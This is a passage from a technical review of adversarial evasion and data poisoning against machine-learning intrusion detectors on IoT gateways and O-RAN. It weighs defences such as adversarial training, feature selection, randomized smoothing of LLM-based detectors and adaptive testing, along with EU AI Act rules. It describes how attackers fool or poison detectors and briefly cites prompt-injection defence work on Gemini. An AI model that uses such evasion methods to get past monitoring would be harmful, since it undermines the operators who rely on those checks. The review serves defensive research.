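elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment showed that retraining a detector can make an evader's knowledge of it outdated. But their new training data was clean and correctly labelled, so the experiment measured the benefit of retraining without its main security risk, poisoned data.

On a live network, each update to the detector also gives an attacker another chance to poison its training data, and the attacker may need only a device on the network and enough time. Never retraining the detector prevents this, but the detector then becomes outdated as traffic changes.

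When Ariffin and colleagues trained their detector only on the newest traffic, it could no longer detect most of the earlier attacks. Keeping a store of old examples brought accuracy back to 99.9%, but an attacker who alters examples in that store can influence every later update, even long after losing access.

Operators can't rely on drift detectors to identify which updates are safe. Nwokoye and colleagues ran a drift detector alongside their models. For one ensemble, it raised no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong, which would have been a useful warning. For a single-tree model, it raised 13 alarms in both cases.

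Whether frequent retraining helps or harms a detector depends largely on who labels the new data. If analysts can confirm the labels, it mostly helps, although they may still miss a well-hidden backdoor. If a gateway labels its own traffic and retrains overnight, any hostile traffic it missed that day is used as an example of normal behaviour.

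## Defences and their cost on small devices

Besides retraining, defences against evasion can make the detector harder to fool or add checks around it. They use processor time, memory or staff attention, or cause extra false alarms. According to *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a model that does well offline may be unsuitable for a gateway if nobody has evaluated its delay, the computation needed to extract features, its memory use, its false positives and its handling of traffic bursts. Studies of defences usually report one or two of these, and rarely on edge hardware.

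### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{e\in E} L\big(M_\theta(F(x)+e),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label for traffic $x$, $E$ is the set of edits the attacker may make, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $L$ is large when the model's answer is wrong. The inner maximum finds the edit that hurts the model most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under those worst edits. In practice, the training software alternates between the two steps.

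For the toy detector described earlier, whether training helps depends on $E$. Its attack records cluster around (0.55, 0.55) and its benign records around (0.45, 0.45). If the attacker can lower both features by 0.1, the central attack record lands exactly on the central benign one, and training cannot separate them. The model must either miss the attack or flag ordinary traffic. But if the attacker can change only $z_1$, training pushes the model to rely on $z_2$, and a rule such as $z_2 > 0.5$ separates the clusters whatever the value of $z_1$.

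*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on five tree-based detectors that keep learning as IoT traffic arrives. After ordinary training, the attack cut one ensemble's accuracy from 99.6% to 83.4% and another's from 99.4% to 91.4%. After adversarial training, it cut both only from 99.3% to 98.5%. The other three adversarially trained models ended between 93.3% and 96.3%.

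The attack was weak, though. It shifted one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and kept the shift only if it changed the model's prediction on its own, so it never found combinations of changes that work together. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they tested the models on records they had already been trained on. While learning from the live stream, the two best ensembles were less accurate and less stable with adversarial training than without it.

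Adversarial training can also fail badly on a particular model. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) studies attacks that make harmless messages look hostile. Its researchers retrained several detectors on Edge-IIoTset, adding 5, 10 or 25 crafted messages for every 100 ordinary ones. Most of the detectors then classified the crafted messages correctly, but one that combined a convolutional network with an LSTM dropped to about 52% accuracy even with the smallest addition.

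A common objection to adversarial training is that the model learns to resist only the attacks in its training set. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) makes this argument, and the conflicting O-RAN results are consistent with it. However, *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) reports a 52.7% gain in robustness with no loss of accuracy, and the gain extended to attackers not considered during hardening. The objection therefore seems to apply more to narrow sets of training examples than to adversarial training as a whole.

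Most of the extra computation happens during training. elShehaby and Matrawy needed 40 to 44 minutes to generate 12,666 manipulated records, or about a fifth of a second each. The finished detector is no larger or slower than before, so a gateway needs extra computation only if it trains the detector itself, and then it needs a good deal. The method of Nwokoye and colleagues can require three extra predictions per numeric feature for every record, which would be 141 for the 47 features in one of the Siemens gateway's detectors.

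Li and Zhang (2026) report a delay of 21.4 milliseconds and a throughput of 650 flows per second for a defended IoT traffic classifier. Both figures can be true only if the system processes about 14 flows at once, which is harder when flows arrive one at a time. Their robustness figures are less useful because the abstract gives both 70.6% accuracy and 90.6% robustness for edits of the same size.

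### Choosing features an attacker can hardly change

A detector that ignores packet sizes cannot be fooled by padding. elShehaby and Matrawy turned this idea into a Perturb-ability Score, which rates how easily a sender can change each feature without breaking the connection or the attack. The score runs from 0 (very hard to change) to 1 (easy) and is the geometric mean of five factors:

$$PS = (s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 s_5)^{1/5}.$$

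| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | Whether the feature is an address, port, protocol or similar identifier | 0 if so, otherwise 1 |
| $s_2$ | Number of values the feature can take | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 for 255 or more |
| $s_3$ | Number $c$ of other features that move with it | $0.5 + 0.5/2^c$ |
| $s_4$ | The sender's access to it | 1 if direct or through one closely related feature, 0.5 if through several, 0 if none |
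| $s_5$ | Whether changing it means altering the whole flow, as with an average | 0.5 if so, otherwise 1 |

A feature's score is zero if any of its factors is zero. Suppose the longest gap between outgoing packets is correlated with two other features. Then $s_3$ is 0.625, the other factors are 1, and the score is 0.91. The average gap has the same $s_3$, but its $s_5$ is 0.5, which lowers its score to 0.79. The researchers call a feature highly changeable if it scores 0.87 or more, so they would always drop the longest gap but could keep the average.

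The strictest version kept only features that scored zero. That left 25 of 47 features in UNSW-NB15, a dataset of simulated network traffic, and 38 of 88 in a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, before further preprocessing. Detection performance barely declined, with the neural network's F1 score on UNSW-NB15 falling from 0.956 to 0.954.

They then ran an existing attack that pads packets without any knowledge of the detector. It had fooled a linear SVM in 22.5% of attempts with TCP traffic and 39.4% with UDP, and a convolutional network in 38.4% with UDP. When the detectors used only zero-scoring features, the attack never succeeded. This was almost inevitable, since padding cannot affect a model that doesn't receive packet sizes.

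The protection the score gives depends on whether its zeros are correct. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, counts the destination port and protocol in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 among the features an attacker sets directly, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy give both a zero. Each view suits a different attack. An intruder breaking into a web server has to use the port the server listens on, but malware that reports to its own controller can use almost any port.

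Identifiers such as addresses and ports also let models learn shortcuts, so Alemayehu and colleagues removed them before training. elShehaby and Matrawy reduce that risk by converting the destination address into a region and the port into an application. In a staged dataset, even the region and application may reveal which traffic is hostile, so the nearly unchanged F1 might not hold on a real network.

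Dropping features is the least demanding defence for a small device and can even save processor time if the gateway stops computing them, but it normally requires retraining the model. The researchers also tried a version without retraining, in which they replaced the features an attacker can change with typical values during use. On recordings of malware traffic, the SVM's detection rate then fell from 99.7% to 30.6%. The convolutional network still detected all the malicious traffic, but false alerts rose from one in 500 to one in nine. The reported attack success was still 0%, because that measure includes only attacks the model would have detected without the manipulation. Adjusting the SVM's threshold and related settings brought its F1 for malicious traffic back up from 0.44 to 0.82.

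### Detecting manipulated inputs

An operator can leave the detector unchanged and add a second model that looks for signs of manipulation. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two such models for IoT traffic. They protect an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags whatever it reproduces badly. Gradient-based changes tend to leave inconsistencies in the traffic. One model looks for these in an image-like version of the traffic, and the other looks for them in features of individual packets.

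*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* reviews several earlier designs. One compares the outputs of an ordinary model with those of an adversarially trained one. Another filters suspicious inputs and passes them through a network meant to remove the manipulation, but its thresholds must be adjusted by hand as traffic shifts, and it can mistake benign traffic for an attack. A simpler approach, feature squeezing, reduces the precision of the inputs so that small edits disappear, but it does little against large ones.

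False alarms are a bigger problem for an input detector than for the main detector, because manipulated flows are presumably much rarer than attacks in general. If 12 of the Siemens gateway's 1.2 million flows an hour were manipulated, an input detector that caught all 12 with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 1,200 ordinary flows. Only about one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. The input detector also needs its own memory and uses computing time on every flow it checks.

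### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. If three detectors each miss 10% of altered attacks, a majority vote misses 2.8% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when all three miss the same attacks.

The Raspberry Pi experiment shows that different models can miss many of the same attacks. The port scanners trained against XGBoost also evaded the convolutional network almost every time, so adding that network to XGBoost would have helped little. However, a scanner trained against the MLP almost never evaded XGBoost. Operators can't assume that different designs make different mistakes, so they have to measure the overlap for their particular models.

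One way to reduce the overlap is to give each model different features. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* reviews an IoT design that does this, so that an attacker who disguises packet sizes still has to get past a model that uses other features. The review notes that nobody has validated the design under changing traffic or on limited hardware.

Hardware is a serious obstacle. With three models of the same size, the Siemens gateway could handle only about 367 flows per second, even using all four threads. The live tests ran at 340, which leaves little room for a burst. Raising an alert whenever any model flags a flow would catch more attacks than a vote, but could triple the false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.6% per model, they could reach 22,000 an hour.

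### Hiding and randomising outputs

An attacker who can't see how the detector responds has to guess. Withholding confidence scores requires no extra computation and is sometimes effective. In the drone study, the ordinary neural network caught almost twice as many altered attacks when the attacker saw only labels as when the attacker saw scores. Withholding scores does not help against an attacker who buys the same gateway and tests it privately, unless the product also hides them from its owner.

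*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense*, from December 2025, goes further with Adaptive Feature Poisoning, a defence meant to mislead an attacker who is probing the detector. It assumes that the attacker watches side effects such as response time. The defence slightly corrupts the detector's own inputs during use and, despite its name, does not involve poisoned training data.

The software first records what normal traffic, processor load and response times look like. It then watches for sudden shifts in load or response time and, when it finds one, checks which traffic features have also moved away from normal. Each feature $i$ receives random noise between $-\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_i$, where

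$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ measures how far the feature has moved, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the defence reacts. The model might receive a packet size of 603 bytes instead of 600. The attacker's measurements should then no longer match the detector's real decision boundary.

The researchers tested it on a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They report accuracy as the main result, but the detection rates changed very differently.

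| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Detection rate without defence | Detection rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

In all three tests the defended detector missed more attacks than the undefended one. Of the 1,314,720 test flows, 143,849 were attacks, so labelling every flow benign would have given 89.06% accuracy. The defended detector's accuracy under silent probing was also 89.06%. Its accuracy had improved because it raised fewer false alarms, but it detected almost no attacks.

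Other figures in the paper conflict. The text gives 89.1% accuracy for the transfer attack, while the table gives 61.5%. The boundary test used 100 records, too few to produce both a 1% detection rate and 90% accuracy.

The paper's best result is 99.3% accuracy and a 97% detection rate when the defence activates selectively. But the defence activated for only 100 flows, and the undefended model had the same scores on ordinary traffic. The result shows that the defence doesn't disrupt normal operation, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the defence stops evasion.

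The defence slowed prediction only slightly, by 5.95% in the probing test and 2.72% in the transfer test. On a small gateway, though, processor load and response time also jump when someone starts a large download, so the defence might activate far more often than it did in the laboratory.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The usual method is randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied to large image classifiers. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Small deliberate changes have little effect on that answer because the random changes are larger.

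If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model gives the winning answer with probability $p$, the answer cannot change as long as the total edit stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of the edit is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. For example, Li uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and 200 noisy copies. If all 200 get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.966 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed radius is 0.456. If no answer is clearly in the majority, the method abstains.

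Li adds noise only to features that a sender can set directly, since an attacker cannot change the others directly. Li tests two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, that read a flow's features as text. The aim is to cover an attacker who changes each of the $n$ settable features by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, which requires a radius of $0.05\sqrt{n}$. The last two columns show the share of test records that each model classified correctly and certified at that radius.

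| Dataset | Features the sender can set | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 25 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 (IoT traffic) | 27 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, with more noisy training examples | 27 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

The IoT dataset was the hardest. With the standard training, LLaMA3-8B abstained on 78% of the IoT records. Doubling the number of noisy training examples cut this to 12% but made the model worse on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each test used at most 168 records, so small differences between the models mean little.

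Models this large can't run on a gateway, since each would take up about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, about 1,600 times the 10 MB limit for edge detectors mentioned earlier. Li also rules out real-time use. Even on a workstation graphics card with 97 GB of memory, certifying a record took between 7 and 20 seconds, judging by Li's total running times.

Smoothing a small model would be easier but still too slow. Li's procedure needs 220 predictions per flow, including 20 to choose the leading answer. At 340 flows per second, the Siemens gateway would need to produce about 75,000 scores per second, but it can produce only 1,100. It would also need a policy for abstentions. Treating them all as alerts could overwhelm the staff, but if they were treated as benign, attackers could try to cause them.

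Certification also gives no guarantee against changes larger than the certified radius. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early certification method for traffic analysis. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that an attack on real traffic still succeeded at a high rate against detectors protected by BARS, because its changes exceeded the certified radius. On some datasets the attack succeeded more often with BARS than without it, probably because the added noise made the detector less accurate.

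*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this gap. Earlier certificates worked poorly when an attacker both changed existing packets and added new ones, and CertTA covers both at once. In tests on six models and two datasets, it gave much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. An attacker can still make changes larger than any certificate covers, but larger changes are also more likely to slow or break the attack.

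### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and can change strategy in response. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models, explains that a well-resourced attacker will optimise against whatever defence is in place, so a test with a fixed attack overestimates the protection.

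Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes several examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs by optimising against what each one measured. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven only obscured the model's gradients. Later researchers tested 13 more, with the same outcome. Most of this work concerned images, but *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) found that intrusion-detection research had only partly addressed adaptive attacks.

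| Defence | Attacker in the test | Adaptive test passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Nwokoye and colleagues) | Queries the defended model, but changes one feature at a time | Only a weak one |
| Perturb-ability Score | Pads packets blindly, using an existing attack | No such test |
| Input detectors for an autoencoder | Knows the model type and features, but not that the added detectors exist | No such test |
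| Adaptive Feature Poisoning | Probes the detector without knowing about the defence | No such test |
| Randomized smoothing (Li) | Anyone who stays within the certified radius | Proof instead of a test, with no guarantee beyond the radius |
| NoiFi, for Wi-Fi sensing | Designs attacks with the defence in mind | Yes |

NoiFi protects models that recognise movement or gestures, so none of the defences in the table has passed a thorough adaptive test on intrusion detection. The Perturb-ability Score would probably resist adaptive attacks best, provided the features it scores as zero really are fixed, because knowing that a detector ignores packet sizes doesn't help an attacker fool it by changing them. An adaptive attacker would look for a feature that the score wrongly treats as fixed. Input detectors are more vulnerable to adaptive attacks, since an attacker who knows what they measure can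 try to avoid leaving those traces.

### Layers around the model

Since no single defence is dependable, an operator can add checks that an attacker must evade as well as the model. Signature rules are the simplest addition, and Ennaji and colleagues note that they raise few false alarms. A rule that matches a known malicious message still matches when the sender pads other packets or waits longer between them, although encryption can hide the message from it. The gateway can also raise an alert whenever a device contacts more than a set number of ports in an hour, so a scanner that evades the model still has to work slowly. Such rules need little memory, but someone has to keep them up to date.

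A second sensor helps if the attacker can't manipulate both sensors in the same way. In the O-RAN experiments, the malicious application hid the jamming from the classifier, but errors on the link still rose. A base station that checked its own error count could have detected that a supposedly clean channel was performing badly. The count would have to come directly from the base station, because the attacker could edit the shared database.

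A larger model upstream can check some of the gateway's decisions without receiving all the traffic. At 340 flows per second, forwarding 1% means sending three or four flows per second, which is less than a kilobyte per second at 47 four-byte features per flow. The gateway should choose some of these flows at random, because its model may classify a disguised attack as benign with high confidence, and a selection of only doubtful cases would then miss it. A 1% random sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of 100 disguised flows, but only a 1% chance of including any particular one. Disguised flows can also evade the larger model, especially if it was trained on the same data, and forwarding even summaries gives up some of the privacy that edge detection offers.

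Limiting what a gateway can do automatically reduces the harm from false alarms, including those an attacker causes deliberately. A gateway could slow a suspicious device for ten minutes instead of disconnecting it, and could stop blocking and alert staff if it has already blocked several devices within an hour. For a medical sensor, it might only alert staff. However, a real intruder keeps some access while the gateway waits for confirmation.

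Human analysts can use evidence that the model never receives, such as a maintenance schedule or a phone call to the device's owner, but there are never enough of them. Even at the Siemens gateway's stricter threshold, there would be about 300 false alerts an hour, which would occupy 25 analysts if each alert took five minutes to review. Grouping alerts by device would considerably reduce the number to review. Most homes have no analyst, so the manufacturer or internet provider would have to review the alerts or leave the decision to the household.

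## The case against deployment without adversarial testing

Before a learned detector goes into a gateway or a base station, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. The argument against making that decision without adversarial testing has four premises:

1. People take accuracy on a benchmark as proof that a detector is secure.
2. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how the detector performs when someone deliberately alters the traffic, or on a network it has never seen.
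3. Attackers can alter traffic in this way with access they could realistically get.
4. The resulting errors reach something critical.

If all four claims are true, an operator who installs an untested detector exposes a critical system to an unmeasured risk. However, the evidence for them is uneven, and the argument combines two kinds of failure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns natural shifts in the data. For example, a detector can fail in a new factory because the data there is different, even if nobody attacks it.

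### Accuracy as evidence of security

Hakim and colleagues observe that almost all published studies train and test a detector on data from the same recording. They argue that these studies' near-perfect results make detection on small devices look largely solved. The creators of all three datasets in their study, for example, reported results only for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

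This is good evidence about researchers' habits, but it doesn't show that manufacturers and operators treat accuracy as proof of security. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that even a sceptical buyer will often have only accuracy figures to compare, since few studies of edge detectors measure anything else.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Some benchmarks are too easy because models can label the traffic correctly without learning what an attack looks like. If every password-guessing attack in a recording targets the same service, a model can learn the service's port number and ignore the guessing. Hakim and colleagues cite a finding by Engelen and colleagues that classifiers could reach high accuracy on CICIDS2017 from the destination port alone. Duplicate records in Edge-IIoTset and simulation artefacts in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 can raise scores in the same way.

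A model that has learned such a shortcut should do badly on other datasets. Hakim and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by training four small detectors on Edge-IIoTset and running them without retraining on two other datasets. Gotham 2025 contains packets from 104 IoT devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 contains flow records from an industrial control testbed.

The three datasets record different features, so the researchers used only the ports, the protocol and four TCP flags, which they could derive for all three. They replaced each port number with one of four categories (none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151), hoping to stop the models from memorising particular ports. This left 16 yes-or-no inputs.

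All four detectors scored an F1 of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. The table shows their results on the other networks with attacks at their natural share (10.6% of Gotham and 7.3% of WUSTL). The proportions of benign traffic flagged are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Detector | Gotham: attacks flagged | Gotham: benign flagged | Gotham: F1 | WUSTL: attacks flagged | WUSTL: benign flagged | WUSTL: F1 |
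|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 0.180 | 98% | 99% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary neural network | 58% | 36% | 0.253 | 74% | 99% | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 0.192 | 73% | 98% | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 0.275 | 67% | 99% | 0.093 |

On the Gotham dataset, the decision tree flagged attacks and benign traffic at almost the same rate, so an alert gave practically no information about whether the traffic was malicious. On the WUSTL dataset, all four detectors flagged a larger share of benign traffic than of attacks. A program that raised an alert for every record would have scored an F1 of 0.136 there, slightly higher than any of the four.

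The researchers also tested the detectors on what they call balanced samples. Every detector then scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham, the reverse of the order in the table, and the researchers conclude that the choice of test can change which network looks harder. That conclusion is doubtful. A balanced sample should be half attacks, but the paper's accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that attacks made up about 10% of the Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL sample. F1 rises with the share of attacks even if the detector doesn't change, so the difference in attack share alone could explain the reversal.

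### Reliance on port numbers

To find out what the models had learned, Hakim and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The five most influential inputs were all port categories. They accounted for 83% of the total influence in the decision tree and 73% in the ordinary neural network.

The tree relied most on whether a record had no destination port. That was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. This feature was therefore almost useless on the other networks. Replacing exact port numbers with categories did not remove the shortcut, because the models learned to rely on the categories instead.

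It is less clear how far this explains the collapse. The researchers don't report how models trained on exact port numbers performed on the other networks, so the categories may have helped a little or not at all. WUSTL also has no TCP flags, so the researchers set all four to zero, which may have contributed to the false alarms. A commercial detector would use far more than 16 inputs and might transfer better.

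Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to this set of inputs. Hakim and colleagues report that Bilal and colleagues left out addresses and ports, yet their detectors still lost up to 30 percentage points of macro-F1 when moved between industrial datasets. Cantone and colleagues saw near-perfect classifiers fall to chance level when moved between datasets from office-type networks.

Labelled data from the new network can help, but not reliably. With 14,805 labelled Gotham records, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.429 with 14,805, and the convolutional network never improved. The tree had an advantage because it was retrained on the old and new data together, while the neural networks continued training on the new data only.

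### Why a new network is no substitute for an attacker

A test on a second network costs less than an adversarial test but cannot replace it, because a detector that does well on another network can still be vulnerable to attack. Hakim and colleagues also attacked each detector on 100 records from its home dataset, using a method that observes only the detector's outputs. Accuracy fell by 44 to 45 percentage points for the decision tree and the convolutional network, and by 88 points, to 6%, for the other two models, which had done best on Gotham.

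The researchers conclude that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Four models and one run of 100 records can't establish that in general, and editing yes-or-no inputs directly doesn't show that any real traffic would have the same effect. But the result does show that a good score on a new network doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Of the four premises, the best supported is that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure either kind of robustness.

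### Realistic access

The most disputed claim is that attackers can make the necessary changes. It is weak when the attacker is an outsider who can't see the features, the model or the alerts, but stronger when the attacker buys the same gateway and practises on it, or gets a malicious application into an O-RAN controller. Han and colleagues' replay tests also show that some attacks can evade a detector and still work.

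If the sceptics are right about access, there is less reason to test detectors against manipulated traffic. There is still just as much reason to test them on a new network, because the detectors that flagged nearly all the benign traffic on WUSTL did so without an adversary.

### Missed attacks among false alerts

Suppose a detector scores a million flows a day, 100 of them hostile, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker then finds a way to disguise hostile flows that cuts the detection rate from 99% to 10%.

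| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile flows detected | 99 | 10 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,098 | 10,009 |

The detector now misses 90 hostile flows a day instead of one, but total alerts have fallen by less than 1%. Even if false alerts were independent of one another, their number would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, so a drop of 89 would not stand out. Real traffic varies more, for example between weekdays and weekends.

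Checking individual alerts reveals the change only slowly. An analyst who examined 100 random alerts a day would find about one real attack daily before the change and one every ten days after it. The analyst might reasonably conclude that there were fewer attacks.

A lower false-positive rate makes the change much easier to see. At 0.01%, the detector would raise about 100 false alerts a day, and the total would fall from 199 to 110. The operator could also send known test attacks through the network every day and count how many the detector flags. This would expose a poisoned detector that had stopped flagging ordinary attacks, but not evasion, because the detector would still flag the undisguised tests.

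### From a missed flow to physical harm

The example shows that errors can go unnoticed, but not that they affect critical systems. A missed flow does no damage if it belongs to a port scan that no attack follows. To cause physical harm, an intruder usually has to get from the network to control equipment and then make it do something dangerous.

The European Commission draws a similar distinction in the AI classification examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page. One example is a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff. The Commission doesn't consider this system high-risk, noting that it operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid.

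That reasoning applies well to a passive sensor, though an undetected intruder might still reach the control system later. It is weaker when equipment acts directly on the model's output, as in the O-RAN experiments, where a wrong classification left the base station on unsuitable radio settings and throughput fell. Whether the premise about critical harm holds therefore depends more on what the detector is connected to than on the type of model.

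### Automatic blocking

A gateway that blocks traffic automatically can do harm even if it misses no attacks. Suppose the million daily flows come from 1,000 devices, with 1,000 flows each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each device gets about ten false alerts a day. If every alert disconnects the device for ten minutes, the average device loses about an hour and a half of service a day.

False alarms tend to fall on devices with unusual traffic, so a detector that blocks the devices it flags might repeatedly disconnect a medical sensor but never an office laptop. A detector that behaved as the four models did on WUSTL would cut off almost the whole network soon after it was switched on. An attacker could also trigger such blocking on purpose.

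CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists unnecessary downtime from false alarms among the risks of AI in industrial systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other US and foreign agencies. Operational technology is equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend points where a person can intervene.

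Automatic blocking is easiest to justify where a wrong block does little harm and is easy to undo, as with a guest's phone. It is hardest to justify where losing the connection could injure someone.

### Comparison with signature systems

The comparison so far has been between a learned detector under attack and the same detector on clean data. But an operator has to choose between that detector and alternatives such as signature systems, which attackers can also evade. CISA and its partners recommend considering whether an established technology already meets the need before adopting a more complex AI system.

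Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of rules catches 40 of the 100 hostile flows a day, disguised or not. The learned detector catches 99% of ordinary attacks and 10% of disguised ones. If a share $q$ of the hostile flows is disguised, it catches

$$99(1-q) + 10q = 99 - 89q$$

of them on average. This is more than 40 as long as $q$ is below about 66%. A detector that fails badly under attack can therefore still be the better choice if few attackers bother to disguise their traffic. The rules might still be preferable if they raise far fewer false alarms, and an operator with enough computing power could run both.

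Given this objection, the fact that someone can fool a learned detector isn't enough reason to avoid using one. Testing is still necessary because the calculation requires the detection rate for disguised attacks, which a benchmark doesn't provide. The rules must be tested on the same altered traffic, or the comparison will favour whichever system hasn't been attacked.

### Other protections on the network

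A detector is also rarely the only protection. Encryption, access controls, software updates and separation between networks can each stop an intrusion that the detector misses. If these measures stop nine in ten of the missed flows from doing harm, the disguise in the earlier example raises the number of harmful flows from 0.1 to 9 a day instead of from 1 to 90, which is still a ninety-fold increase.

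How reassuring this is depends on the site. A power company may have several layers of protection and staff to watch them, but in a home full of cheap cameras and plugs, the gateway may be the main protection. People may also neglect other checks once they have a detector. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the AI fails to detect it.

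### The EU AI Act

Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to requiring adversarial testing (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

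Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which could happen if a gateway labels its own traffic and retrains on it. But the article sets no minimum detection rate under attack and requires no particular test. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

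The requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and many intrusion detectors will fall outside that category. An AI system can be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure. However, the Act's explanatory text, quoted on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so the grid monitor in the Commission's example is not covered.

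An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or radio equipment. The exclusion doesn't apply in this case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a cybersecurity component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people's health and safety or property. Both false negatives and false positives can count as failures. Financial loss alone or a minor loss of service is not enough.

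The product must also require an independent conformity assessment, although the draft accepts some procedures in which manufacturers assess themselves against mandatory standards. A detector inside a hospital device could therefore qualify if missing an intrusion might injure a patient, but one in a home router probably wouldn't if its failure only slowed the internet connection.

The classification of AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices has been unsettled. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that the Commission had earlier interpreted the rules more broadly and considered these components high-risk. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified the definition of a safety component, but kept the rule that a component can qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

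The same regulation postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A gateway model already on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Manufacturers may also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. A product that meets that law's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers that part.

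### O-RAN specifications and industrial guidance

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that standardises O-RAN, sets security requirements for third-party applications. According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, each xApp needs a certificate signed by the operator, and the controller must authenticate the xApp before giving it access to the shared database. The platform also checks that nobody has altered the software package, and limits each application's access by role or attributes.

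These controls would stop an unknown application from editing a classifier's inputs, but not necessarily an approved one, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the code is harmless. The paper cites a US government review which acknowledged that dormant malicious code can escape detection at installation and activate later. The Alliance's technical reports identify threats to machine learning and call for stronger access controls, but the requirements described in the paper concern identity, integrity and permissions, not how well a model withstands altered inputs.

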